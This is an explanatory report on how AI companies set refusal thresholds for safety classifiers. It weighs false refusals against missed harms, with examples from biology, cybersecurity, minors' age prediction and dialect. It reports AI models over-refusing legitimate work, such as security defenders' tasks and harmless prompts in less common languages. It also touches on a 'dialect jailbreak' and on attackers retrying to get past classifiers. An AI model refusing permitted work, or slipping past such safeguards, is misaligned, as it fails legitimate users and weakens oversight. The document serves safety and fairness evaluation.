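Experts in the relevant field should decide which requests are legitimate. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a security request by five properties. Harm depends on how much the answer would contribute to an attack and how risky that attack is. Benefit depends on how much the answer helps defenders and how often legitimate users make such a request. The fifth property, technical complexity, affects both. The paper gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could be routine testing or the start of a break-in. Only someone who knows the profession can say how often its members make this request.

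The experts also need to know whether they are judging if the policy intended a block or if the request was legitimate. Anthropic's system card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, sending a vaccine researcher's virology question to the fallback is not a false positive, because Anthropic intends to block virology. But it is still a false refusal, because the request was legitimate. A company should report both rates. Better training can reduce blocks that the policy never intended, but the researcher's questions will still be blocked until the company changes the policy or grants verified access.

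Testers must also decide which responses count as refusals. In Claude Code, a fallback model answers blocked requests to Fable 5. The Batch reports that the tool noted the switch in a separate log, so anyone who read only the answers would have missed it. Through Anthropic's API, the same block produced an outright refusal unless the tester had turned on the fallback.

Refusals by a model itself can be harder to spot. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) examined 1,743 responses in which Google's open model Gemma 3 failed to do a simple writing task. Only 38 were explicit refusals. In the other 1,705, the model evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. Counting phrases such as "I cannot" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

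### How many requests to test

Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks a share *p* of a group's legitimate requests. If the requests are independent, the chance that it blocks none of *n* requests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

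A tester who sees no false refusals in 300 requests can therefore conclude that the true rate is probably below 1%. To show that a group's rate is below 0.05%, the tester would need about 6,000 requests with no false refusals. The 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics show only that the rate for such questions is probably below 7%, a limit more than 100 times the average rate Anthropic published for its second-generation classifiers.

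By the same arithmetic, if a classifier blocks all 15 questions, its true block rate is probably above 80%. For results between none blocked and all blocked, the table below uses the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a percentage.

| Subject in the probe | Blocked | Rate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 100% | 80–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 73% | 48–89% |
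| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 60% | 36–80% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 53% | 30–75% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–20% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% | 0–7% |

Even this small probe is strong evidence that the classifiers treated biology differently from philosophy. It is much weaker evidence for its author's claim that they blocked high-school biology more often than virology. Only four of the 30 questions in those two subjects got through, all in virology. If the classifiers blocked both subjects at the same underlying rate, all four would still fall in a single subject about one time in ten.

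The ranges account only for random sampling error. The tester took the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random selection, and exam questions differ from what people usually ask an AI model. The probe's author also points out that Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time.

A random sample of all traffic is an inefficient way to study a small group. In the earlier example, 10,000 random requests would include about 200 from life scientists, with about four false refusals. If the company instead sampled 1,000 requests from life scientists, it could expect about 20 false refusals, which would give an estimate of 2%, with a range of 1.3 to 3.1%.

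These calculations treat each request as separate evidence. If one biologist sends 50 similar questions about the same experiment, the classifier will probably treat them all alike, and the tester will learn little more from them than from one question. A sample should therefore include many people, and the range should be wider when a few of them supply most of the requests.

### How the harmless sample moves the result

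A threshold set to flag a fixed share of harmless messages depends on whose messages are used to set it. Karne's seven monitors were set to flag 1% of WildChat messages. Karne reports that, with the same thresholds, they flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of a sample from another collection of chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Both samples consisted of ordinary chat messages, and Karne filtered them in the same way. But about 46% of the WildChat messages were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS messages, and 28% of the LMSYS messages contained markers where personal information had been removed. Karne does not establish which difference raised the rate.

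Holding the false refusal rate at 1% on the LMSYS sample required looser thresholds, which flagged only 0.2 to 0.5% of the WildChat messages. A company could truthfully advertise a 1% false refusal rate with either the WildChat or the LMSYS threshold, but the monitors missed more harm with the LMSYS one. Of the 344 harmful requests that the target model answered only when they were worded softly, WildGuard missed 177 with the WildChat threshold and 258 with the LMSYS threshold, while Qwen3Guard missed 245 and 330.

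Filtering the data can make a classifier look better than it is. Karne left out conversations flagged as toxic, messages longer than 3,072 characters and everything after a user's first message. These filters are sensible for comparing monitors on clean data, but they probably remove harmless users who are especially likely to be refused, such as someone who quotes an abusive message to ask for advice or a doctor who pastes in a long patient record.

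Other test sets instead overstate the false refusal rate because they consist of harmless prompts that look dangerous. MORBench, from *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025), has 8,400 seemingly toxic prompts in seven languages and 12 categories. Such prompts are useful for comparing two classifiers on difficult cases, but a 20% refusal rate on them does not mean that a fifth of ordinary users would be refused.

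A company should publish the source, language mix and filters of its sample of harmless requests, and check the chosen threshold on a separate sample from each group. If false refusal rates differ between groups, adjusting thresholds cannot always fix this, because an imperfect classifier cannot equalise every kind of error rate when the share of harmful requests differs between groups.

### Security defenders

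Most research on differences between groups concerns refusals by the models themselves, so it can only suggest which groups a company ought to test.

The study of student defenders by Campbell and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of refusals in one occupation. The three models it covered refused 12.2% of the defenders' requests overall, but their individual rates varied widely, with 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open model Llama 3.3.

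Refusal rates varied even more by task. The models refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to an incident, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

Avoiding those words would probably not solve the problem. Campbell and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. Classifiers that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning ranked a refused prompt above an answered one about 83% of the time. Those that used only the suspicious words and any claim of authorisation did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models seem to react to how closely a request resembles an attack, and much defensive work resembles one.

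Users who stated a legitimate role were refused more often, and the statement itself seems to be part of the reason. Removing such statements from refused prompts lowered the refusal rate for that set of tasks from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than a comparison between different prompts, because the tasks stayed the same. But some refused prompts might have succeeded on a second attempt without any rewording.

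The models refused 50% of prompts that contained both a suspicious word and a claim of authorisation. This is the study's most striking figure but also its weakest because, judging by the published percentages, only about ten prompts had both. Five refusals out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24 to 76%.

For newer systems, the public evidence on defenders is mostly individual complaints. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, saying that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking it to write secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. These reports show that such blocks happened but not how often, because people who weren't blocked had little reason to post about it.

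### Languages

Several open models refuse harmful requests less often in languages with less text on the web. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three such models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language. They grouped the languages by how much text each contributes to Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the languages with the most text, such as English and Japanese, and 43.9% in those with the least, such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba.

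In this last group, the models also refused 9.8% of harmless prompts on average. That figure is probably a slight overestimate, because the AI system that judged the responses mistook answers for refusals more often than the reverse. Missed harms were the larger problem for these speakers, so a company that looked only at false refusals could conclude that it was serving them well.

The researchers also found that the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in the less common languages, but the harmful prompts had lower scores. A threshold based on English and other common languages could therefore let too many of them through. Often, one or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language were enough to find a better threshold.

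*TukaBench* (2026) tested models on harmless prompts in English and six African languages. The refusal rate was often near 50%, far above the 9.8% that Aziz and colleagues measured, though the two studies used different models and prompts. *TukaBench* suggests that the models may have reacted to unsafe-looking words instead of the meaning of the sentence.

TukaBench also counts deflections, which are incoherent or off-target answers. These were more common in the African languages than in English, and their rate differed more clearly between languages than the refusal rate did. The refusal rate doesn't count someone who asks a harmless question in Igbo and gets an irrelevant answer, even though that person wasn't helped.

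Common languages can also have high false refusal rates. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studied models asked to rewrite hateful text without the hate, a task that content moderators might give them. False refusals were substantially more common in Spanish, although the refused Spanish texts were about as long as the others. The researchers suggest that informal language and idioms may be responsible. A company that tests only English and a few rare languages would miss a problem like this.

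### Dialect and stated identity

Concern about dialect began with hate speech classifiers. In 2019, Sap and colleagues showed that these classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. That result is a reason to test current chatbots, but they work differently, so it can't be used to estimate their error rates.

Haq and Saldías compared the effect of what users say about themselves with the effect of how they write. They gave two open models about 2,200 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence completion of each. In some versions, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the English dialect of Singapore.

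One model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, refused nothing. The other, Gemma-3-12B, was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse or evade the request when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be white. For users who claimed to be Singaporean, the rate was 1.8 points lower than for white users. Only one word in the biography changed, so the stated identity must have caused the difference. But nearly all the failures were evasions, and some may be due more to an unfinished sentence than to a sensitive subject.

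The results for dialect are harder to interpret. Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which writing in dialect bypasses the model's safeguards. Gemma evaded the task 630 times when the user claimed to be Black but only 116 times when the instruction was in African American English. However, the dialect versions also had no biography, and the standard English version without a biography led to only 95 evasions, so most of the drop seems to come from leaving out the biography. The Singlish version led to only 16 evasions, which is better evidence for their claim. The study used a single artificial sentence for each dialect, and real speakers might get different results.

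Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested many more models but assigned identities to the models rather than to the users. They instructed 16 open models to take on one of 15 identities, such as a Black person or a Muslim, and then to classify texts. A model that refused could therefore have been refusing to play the role.

Averaged across models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% for the Black identity, 12.3% for the white one and 4.2% for an able-bodied person. The choice of model made a much larger difference. Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the time when asked to rate how offensive a text was, while the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. But newer versions did not always refuse less. The rate was 0.2% for Gemma 7B and 13.2% for its successor, Gemma 2 9B. Identity mattered less in more capable models. A company that replaces its model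 or retrains its classifier should therefore measure each group's rate again.

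## Weighing the errors and computing a threshold

A company has to decide how bad a false refusal is compared with a missed harm before it can set the threshold, even if it knows exactly how often its classifier wrongly refuses each group. Once it has decided, it can compute the threshold with a line of algebra.

### The break-even point

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *F* the cost of a false refusal and *M* the cost of a missed harm. Blocking the request does damage only if the request is legitimate, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. Answering does damage only if the request is harmful, so the expected loss is *pM*. Blocking is better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

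*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If *F* = 1 and *M* = 999, the company should block every request that is more than 0.1% likely to be harmful. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests that each have a 0.2% chance of being harmful. The expected loss is 2 × 999 = 1,998 if it answers them all and 998 if it blocks them all. Blocking is better, even though an average of 998 of the 1,000 people did nothing wrong.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *M* to *F*. When *M* is much larger than *F*, the threshold is close to *F*/*M*, so a tenfold increase in *M* cuts the threshold to about a tenth. Both values should count only the difference that blocking makes, so *M* includes only harm that the block prevents, and *F* is smaller when a good fallback answers the question.

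By the same formula, a threshold *t* implies that a missed harm is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false refusal. If the scores were true probabilities, the common setting of 0.5 would mean the two are equally bad.

Some rules that look neutral imply extreme ratios. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of classifiers that guard language models, uses the Youden index, which picks the threshold that maximizes the share of harmful requests caught plus the share of harmless requests let through. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, 1% of the harmless requests is 9,999 times as many requests as 1% of the harmful ones. Weighting the two shares equally therefore treats one missed harm as 9,999 times as bad as one false refusal. The study's "pessimistic" threshold equals the lowest score of any known harmful example. It catches every harmful request in the sample, however many harmless ones it blocks,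 as if *M* were infinite. A single harmless request mislabelled as harmful could lower this threshold a lot.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The formula needs calibrated scores. If a classifier is calibrated, then 20% of the requests it scores at 0.2, for example, are harmful. A classifier can rank requests well without being calibrated, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores.

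Many safety classifiers are poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that several, including three versions of Llama Guard, tended to be overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard gave less reliable probabilities than some other classifiers, although both were among the best at separating safe from unsafe text. The best-calibrated model in that comparison still had an average calibration error of 8.75 percentage points, nearly 90 times a threshold of 0.1%. That average covers the whole range of scores, so the error near 0.1% could be much smaller, but a company would have to check.

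Calibration on a test set can also fail in real use, because test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of harmful requests than ordinary traffic does. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a set in which half the requests are harmful, but only one in 10,000 real requests is. The odds that a real request is harmful are then the odds implied by its score divided by 9,999. A score of 0.99 means a 99% chance that a request is harmful on the test set, but only about a 1% chance in real use. For this classifier, the 0.1% threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.91, and an operator who entered 0.001 as the cut-off instead would block almost everything.

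Several methods can correct a model's confidence scores. Temperature scaling shrinks or stretches them all by one factor, which the operator fits on labelled examples. Contextual calibration estimates the model's bias from an input with no content, then removes that bias. In the 2024 study, contextual calibration worked better for requests and temperature scaling for answers.

A company can also choose a threshold without estimating probabilities. It takes a labelled sample, adjusts it to the real base rate, and, for each possible threshold, adds up *M* for every missed harm and *F* for every false refusal. It then uses the threshold with the lowest total. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) compared the two approaches on a different task, deciding which support tickets a machine may route without a human. Thresholds chosen on labelled data reduced the modelled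 cost for all four trained classifiers. The fixed break-even formula, applied to the weak confidence scores of prompted language models, sent every ticket to a human in seven test conditions. With that formula, a safety classifier with equally weak scores would block every request.

Some detectors produce scores that are not probabilities. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) score a request by how far the model's internal activity lies from its usual activity on safe requests. A distance of 40 can't be used in the formula until someone labels examples and measures how often requests at that distance are harmful. The researchers used labels for about 1% of the data to adjust their scores.

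The labelled sample has to resemble the harm the company worries about. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter called Jev on two sets of harmful prompts. Moving the threshold made much more difference on one set, XSTest, because its prompts had lower scores and were harder for Jev to classify. The study also warns against choosing the threshold with the best F1 score, a standard measure of classification accuracy, because that threshold may not produce the fewest harmful answers at a tolerable rate of false refusals. A company also cannot copy a threshold from one model to another. *RISA* (2026), a study of how to correct models' refusals, concludes that a single manually chosen threshold cannot replace one calibrated for each model.

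### A judgment between persons

A homeowner who adjusts a smoke alarm can choose the ratio of *M* to *F* to suit herself, because she bears both the noise when toast burns and the danger when a fire goes undetected. When an AI company chooses the ratio, a virologist whose legitimate request is refused bears *F* and a stranger harmed by a request the classifier missed bears *M*, though neither took part in the decision. Setting *M* at 999 times *F* means accepting up to 999 false refusals, each wasting an afternoon in a laboratory, to spare one stranger a loss.

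Weights make this judgment explicit. If *v* is the weight on the refused person's loss and *w* is the weight on the victim's, the threshold becomes *vF* / (*vF* + *wM*). With the numbers above, doubling *v* raises the threshold from 0.1% to 0.2%.

The simplest choice is equal weights, which count a loss the same whoever bears it. This gives the smallest total loss, and people who did not know whether they would be the virologist or the stranger would have good reason to agree to it. But minimizing the total can put almost all the false refusals on one small profession. A defender of equal weights can reply that the fault lies in using the same *F* for everyone, since a biologist's tenth refusal in a week may end a project, while a single refusal wastes a minute of a casual user's time. Measuring these losses properly would give more protection to people who are refused often, even with equal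 weights, but it would give no extra protection to someone who is badly off for other reasons.

### Heavier weights for worse-off people

Welfare economists often count a loss more heavily when it falls on a poorer person. Hanna and Olken (2018) used such weights in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* to ask whether a government with a fixed budget should pay everyone a little or try to pay only the poor.

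Officials in Indonesia and Peru cannot observe most people's incomes, so they predict them from details such as roofing material or refrigerator ownership. Hanna and Olken used surveys of 263,705 Indonesian and 46,305 Peruvian households that recorded both these details and how much each household consumed. They fitted the prediction on half the households and tested it on the other half. It explained between 53% and 66% of the differences in consumption, so every eligibility cut-off left out some poor households and let in some richer ones.

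They then moved the cut-off step by step. A higher cut-off covers more households but divides the same money among them, so each gets less. For each cut-off, they calculated total welfare as

*U* = Σ (*y* + *b*)<sup>1−ρ</sup> / (1 − ρ),

where *y* is a household's income per person, *b* is its benefit per person, and ρ (rho) determines how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. An additional dollar adds (*y* + *b*)<sup>−ρ</sup> to the total. In the main calculation ρ is 3, so a dollar is worth 2³ = 8 times as much to one person as to another with twice the resources.

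The best Indonesian programme covered about 19% of people and excluded 58.2% of the poor. About 33 of every 100 Indonesian households were meant to benefit, and this programme would reach roughly 14 of them and 5 others. The best Peruvian programme covered about 18% of people and excluded 52.4% of the poor. Both programmes miss most of the poor, despite the extra weight placed on them, because the budget is fixed and each household added at the cut-off takes money from households that the government predicts to be even poorer.

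A safety classifier has no such budget, since answering a virologist takes nothing away from a student. The case for narrow targeting therefore does not apply to AI, but the method of weighting does. Suppose the people a classifier refuses have half the resources of the people its missed harms would hurt, and both losses are modest sums of money. If the threshold starts at 0.1%, a ρ of 1 raises it to 0.2%, a ρ of 3 to 0.8%, and a ρ of 5 to 3.1%. Hanna and Olken reached qualitatively the same conclusion with all three values, but for the classifier, the threshold is about fifteen times higher with a ρ of 5 than with a ρ of 1.

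The best argument for such weights is that a refused medical question matters more to someone who cannot afford a doctor. One objection is that companies rarely know their users' incomes, but they can weight groups instead, for example by counting false refusals more heavily in languages whose speakers have few other models to use. A harder objection is that income is a poor guide to how much a person loses from a poisoning, so these weights suit only losses that resemble lost income, time or services.

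Hanna and Olken's calculation also leaves out how officials behave. *Bribes, Bureaucracy and the Case for a Universal Basic Income* (Batabyal, 2026) describes newer research suggesting that universal payments may work better in India because targeting encourages corruption. Hanna and Olken do discuss another drawback of targeting, that similar people get different treatment. They compared each household with others within five percentiles of its income. At middling cut-offs, one household received the benefit and the other did not in about 20% of these comparisons in Peru and 30% in Indonesia. A classifier is inconsistent in the same way when it allows one nurse's question and blocks a nearly identical one from another nurse. This inconsistency disappears if the system blocks everyone or no one, so consistency alone is a poor reason to choose a threshold.

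### Caps on either error

A company can instead limit one error and minimise the other. A cap on false refusals, for example, might require that no group's rate exceed 1%. The main advantage of a cap is that outsiders can check whether the company meets it without agreeing on the value of *M*. Applying the cap to each group also prevents a good average from hiding a profession that the system hardly serves.

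*Learning What to Skip* (2026) uses this kind of cap to decide which steps a team of AI agents can leave out. A threshold qualifies only if the upper end of a confidence range for the loss stays below the limit, and it must do so separately for each source of data because pooling can hide losses. The method then chooses the cheapest threshold that qualifies. Under the same test with a 1% cap, a classifier threshold that produced 5 false refusals in 1,000 requests from biologists would fail, because the upper end of the 95% range is about 1.2%. The same rate in 5,000 requests would pass, with an upper end of about 0.7%.

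This cap causes trouble when a group's legitimate requests closely resemble attacks. Keeping the false refusal rate for virologists to 1% could mean answering most people who pretend to be virologists. Supporters of a cap can reply that a company that exceeds it could be required to improve the classifier or offer verified access instead of loosening the threshold.

A cap on expected missed harm protects people who never use the system. If the classifier receives *N* requests, of which a share *b* is harmful, and catches a share *c* of those, the expected missed harm is *Nb*(1 − *c*)*M*. Suppose 100 of a million monthly requests are harmful, each missed one causes *M* = 1,000 units of harm, and the company will accept 5,000 units a month. It can miss five, so it chooses the loosest threshold that catches 95% of harmful requests. The argument for this cap is that bystanders get little from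 the answer a virologist receives and never agreed to the risk, so a company should not be able to justify harming them by pointing to its users' convenience.

This cap, however, ignores the harm done by the extra false refusals needed to meet it. If catching the 95th harmful request means 50,000 more false refusals, the cap requires them, even if each does one unit of harm and missing that request would do only 1,000. A defender can answer that the cap makes this tradeoff visible and that the company can then argue openly for a higher limit. If the company used a formula with a private value of *M* instead, nobody outside the company would know it had made a choice.

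### Misuse of biology

In biology, *M* is very large and very uncertain. This example assumes that a false refusal costs $10 in lost time, that a biological attack does damage equivalent to $1 trillion, and that one harmful answer in a million leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. These assumptions make *M* $1 million. The table varies *M* tenfold in each direction.

| Assumed *M* | Ratio of *M* to *F* | Block if the chance of harm exceeds about |
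|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 million | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $10 million | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Suppose also that one biology question in 100,000 is harmful. With the middle value of *M*, an average biology question is on the borderline. With the lowest value, the system should block only questions at least ten times as likely as average to be harmful, so nearly every student and doctor gets an answer. With the highest, it should block all questions except those at most a tenth as likely as average to be harmful, which could mean blocking most of biology. Informed people could easily disagree about *M* by a factor of ten, and a difference of that size is enough to turn a narrow filter into a ban on the subject.

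A company that considers the three values equally likely should use their average, $3.7 million, which puts the threshold at about 1 in 370,000. The highest value contributes about 90% of that average, so the estimate with the least evidence may determine the threshold. This makes trials of how much AI helps novices and experts very important.

The formula also requires more precision than anyone can prove a classifier has. To show that fewer than one in a million requests with a certain score are harmful, a company would need about three million such requests, all correctly labelled and none harmful. Labelling is especially hard in this field. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with such work looks much the same whether it comes from a drug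 developer or a poisoner, so even an expert could not label it with confidence.

Given these limits, a broad block like the one Fable 5 launched with is a defensible response to a high estimate of *M*. The narrower classifier that replaced it in August 2026 is harder to judge. Anthropic verified that it would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but did not give a rate of missed harms in its announcement. Without that rate, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 85% fall in biology fallbacks came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

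### Minors and adults in chatbots

Errors in age prediction are easier to weigh because each one mainly affects one user rather than threatening thousands of people. The harm can still be grave. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* describes OpenAI's age-prediction plan as a response to lawsuits and news stories about teenagers' suicides.

The missed harm is a minor treated as an adult. OpenAI says its under-18 version is supposed to reduce content such as graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, depictions of self-harm and encouragement of unhealthy dieting. The false refusal is an adult who loses access to such material until they pass an identity check. OpenAI wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that "we prioritize teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom" when they conflict. It also called a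 possible ID requirement "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, as 404 Media reported.

The ratios in this table are assumed. ChatGPT has about 100 million under-age users a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, and more than a billion users in total, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The probability that a user is a minor is therefore roughly 10% before the system knows anything else.

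| Assumed ratio of *M* to *F* | Treat the user as a minor if the probability exceeds | Unknown user (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | Adult version |
| 5 | 17% | Adult version |
| 20 | 4.8% | Teenage version |
| 50 | 2.0% | Teenage version |

OpenAI chooses the teenage version when it is unsure of a user's age. If it did so for someone it knew nothing about, it would be treating a misclassified minor as more than nine times as bad as a misclassified adult, because nine is the ratio at which the better choice switches from the adult version to the teenage one.

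In practice, the system may be much looser. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, spent many days in 2026 testing accounts registered to adults. None switched to the teenage version, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Because these were test accounts, the result doesn't measure the error rate for real teenagers, but it is hard to reconcile with a low threshold.

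OpenAI's system reportedly misclassified 12% of minors as adults at times, but this figure doesn't settle the matter either without the share of adults misclassified as minors. Both rates are needed because OpenAI could reduce the 12% to zero by putting everyone in the teenage version.

*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to compare both errors for a different system, which uses a language model to judge a speaker's age from the conversation alone. The researchers tested it on 1,665 artificial Chinese dialogues, half of them by minors. The full system looks up similar past cases and checks details such as school timetables. The share of adults flagged is calculated from the published precision and recall, and the last column applies the rates to 1,000 users, assuming 100 are minors.

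| Version | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Errors per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9.6% | 6.2% | 10 minors, 56 adults |
| Without similar cases and other context | 7.7% | 14.1% | 8 minors, 127 adults |
| Language model with a simple prompt | 11.8% | 17.9% | 12 minors, 161 adults |

The simple prompt is worse on both errors, so no value of *M* could justify it. Of the other two options, removing the context protects about 1.8 more minors but wrongly restricts about 72 more adults, so it is worthwhile only if a missed minor is at least 39 times as bad as a restricted adult. These rates may not apply to a real service, because the dialogues were synthetic and Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose adults who are easy to mistake for teenagers, such as university students preparing for exams.

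Error rates can be far worse when children speak instead of typing. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of children under 13 to three AI models. The models judged the children to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. When asked whether a child was above an age limit, one model gave answers that contradicted its own estimate of the child's age. A company that calibrated its threshold on text would have to recalibrate it for voice.

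Both *F* and *M* also change with the product. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version launched in August 2026 bars the chatbot from using romantic language or calling itself a friend, which raises *F* because misclassified adults lose more. A minor who ends up in the adult version loses only the protection that the teenage version actually provides, and the Youth AI Safety Institute found that the new version missed more than one in four cases in which it should have directed a teenager to crisis support. These failures lower *M* and weaken the case for a strict threshold. In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely postponed its plan to allow erotic chats for adults. If it introduces them, *M* will rise and the threshold should fall.

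Repeated predictions misclassify more people over time than a single prediction does. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a new prediction can move someone from the adult version to the teenage one. If each monthly prediction had an independent 1% chance of misclassifying an adult, about 11% of unverified adults would be misclassified at least once within a year. Since OpenAI removes the restrictions once an adult has verified their age, *F* is mostly a one-off loss of privacy and time.

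### Anthropic's safety margin and four categories of cyber use

A company can sort requests into categories and decide once for each category, instead of estimating *M* and *F* for each request. Anthropic does this for cybersecurity, with four categories that differ in how much they help attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What the Fable 5 classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block all of it |
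| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, breaking out of virtual machines | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known professionals |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding weaknesses that other tools can find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, installing patches, analysing malware, training | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

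For prohibited uses, attackers gain far more than defenders, so *M* is large relative to *F*. *F* is still not zero, because defenders regularly use some of the listed techniques, such as evading detection, to test their own systems. For high-risk dual use, both *M* and *F* are large. A penetration test and a criminal intrusion can involve identical requests. Anthropic says they differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, but the text of a request seldom proves either.

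Anthropic also adjusts *M* for what attackers can already get. It rates finding a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models could not find it, and as low-risk if they could. Its draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards) applies the same principle, using the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. *M* can therefore fall to almost nothing while the model's answer stays the same, so categories need regular review.

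The safety margin blocks harmless work in the two lower-risk categories, including many requests from people who scan publicly accessible servers, research the encryption that protects web traffic, or look for weaknesses that ordinary tools already find. Anthropic does not intend to block benign uses such as debugging, fixing a known flaw or studying for a certificate, but says the margin is the likely reason when the classifiers do block them. The biology classifier had a similar margin. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when its writer asked "What is protein?" in June 2026, the weaker model answered. The same question soon worked normally.

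A separate safety margin makes sense because attackers can manipulate the score. If clever wording makes a harmful request look ten times less likely to be harmful, the threshold has to be about ten times lower to catch it. If every score were an accurate probability, a margin would be a mistake, because the formula already lowers the threshold when *M* is large and lowering it again would count the severity twice. Anthropic makes the related point that, with a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway. A company should state how much of its margin is for manipulation and how much is for severity, because a classifier that is harder to fool would justify reducing only the part for manipulation.

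### Repeated attempts

The break-even formula treats each request as a separate event, but an attacker can keep trying. If a classifier stops 95% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. Reducing that chance to 10% by changing the threshold alone would require catching about 99.9% of attempts, which would probably cause many more false refusals.

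Monitoring the account is much less burdensome and leaves the classifier and its threshold unchanged. If the company suspends an account after three blocked requests, the attacker has about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of succeeding before the third block.

Detection over several requests can even justify a looser threshold for each one. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and a suspicious type of request is 20 times as common from attackers as from other people. After one such request, the probability that the account belongs to an attacker is 0.02%, which is below the 0.1% threshold, so the system answers. After two, it is 0.4%, and the system blocks the request. After three, it is about 7%, which is enough to justify a human investigation. An ordinary user who asks one odd question therefore gets an answer, whereas a strict filter on single requests would have blocked the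 question.

This calculation assumes that requests are independent evidence, but a biologist's similar questions about one experiment are not independent. Suppose the false refusal rate is 0.05% for ordinary users and 2% for biologists. Even if the errors were independent, a rule that suspends accounts after three blocks would have about a 1.4% chance of suspending an ordinary user who sends 1,000 requests within a month, and a 76% chance of suspending a biologist who sends 200. The company should instead compare an account with others that do the same kind of work, and have a person review it before suspending it.

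Anthropic supplements its classifiers with offline monitoring, which looks for patterns of misuse after conversations have ended. It rates jailbreaks that need many retries as less severe, since they take attackers more effort. Needing retries is a much bigger obstacle if someone notices them. Attackers can also spread attempts over many accounts, so the company has to link accounts as well as count requests. Offline monitoring can't retract an answer already given, so it is most useful against attacks that need a long series of answers and least useful where a single answer is enough. A strict threshold on each request is most justified for those single-answer attacks.

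## Choosing one threshold or several

If a company applies one threshold to everyone, it treats requests with the same score the same way, but one group can still receive far more false refusals than another. Better training can remove some of these differences, but others are unavoidable when harmful requests make up a larger share of one group's traffic than another's.

### Three measures that two groups cannot share

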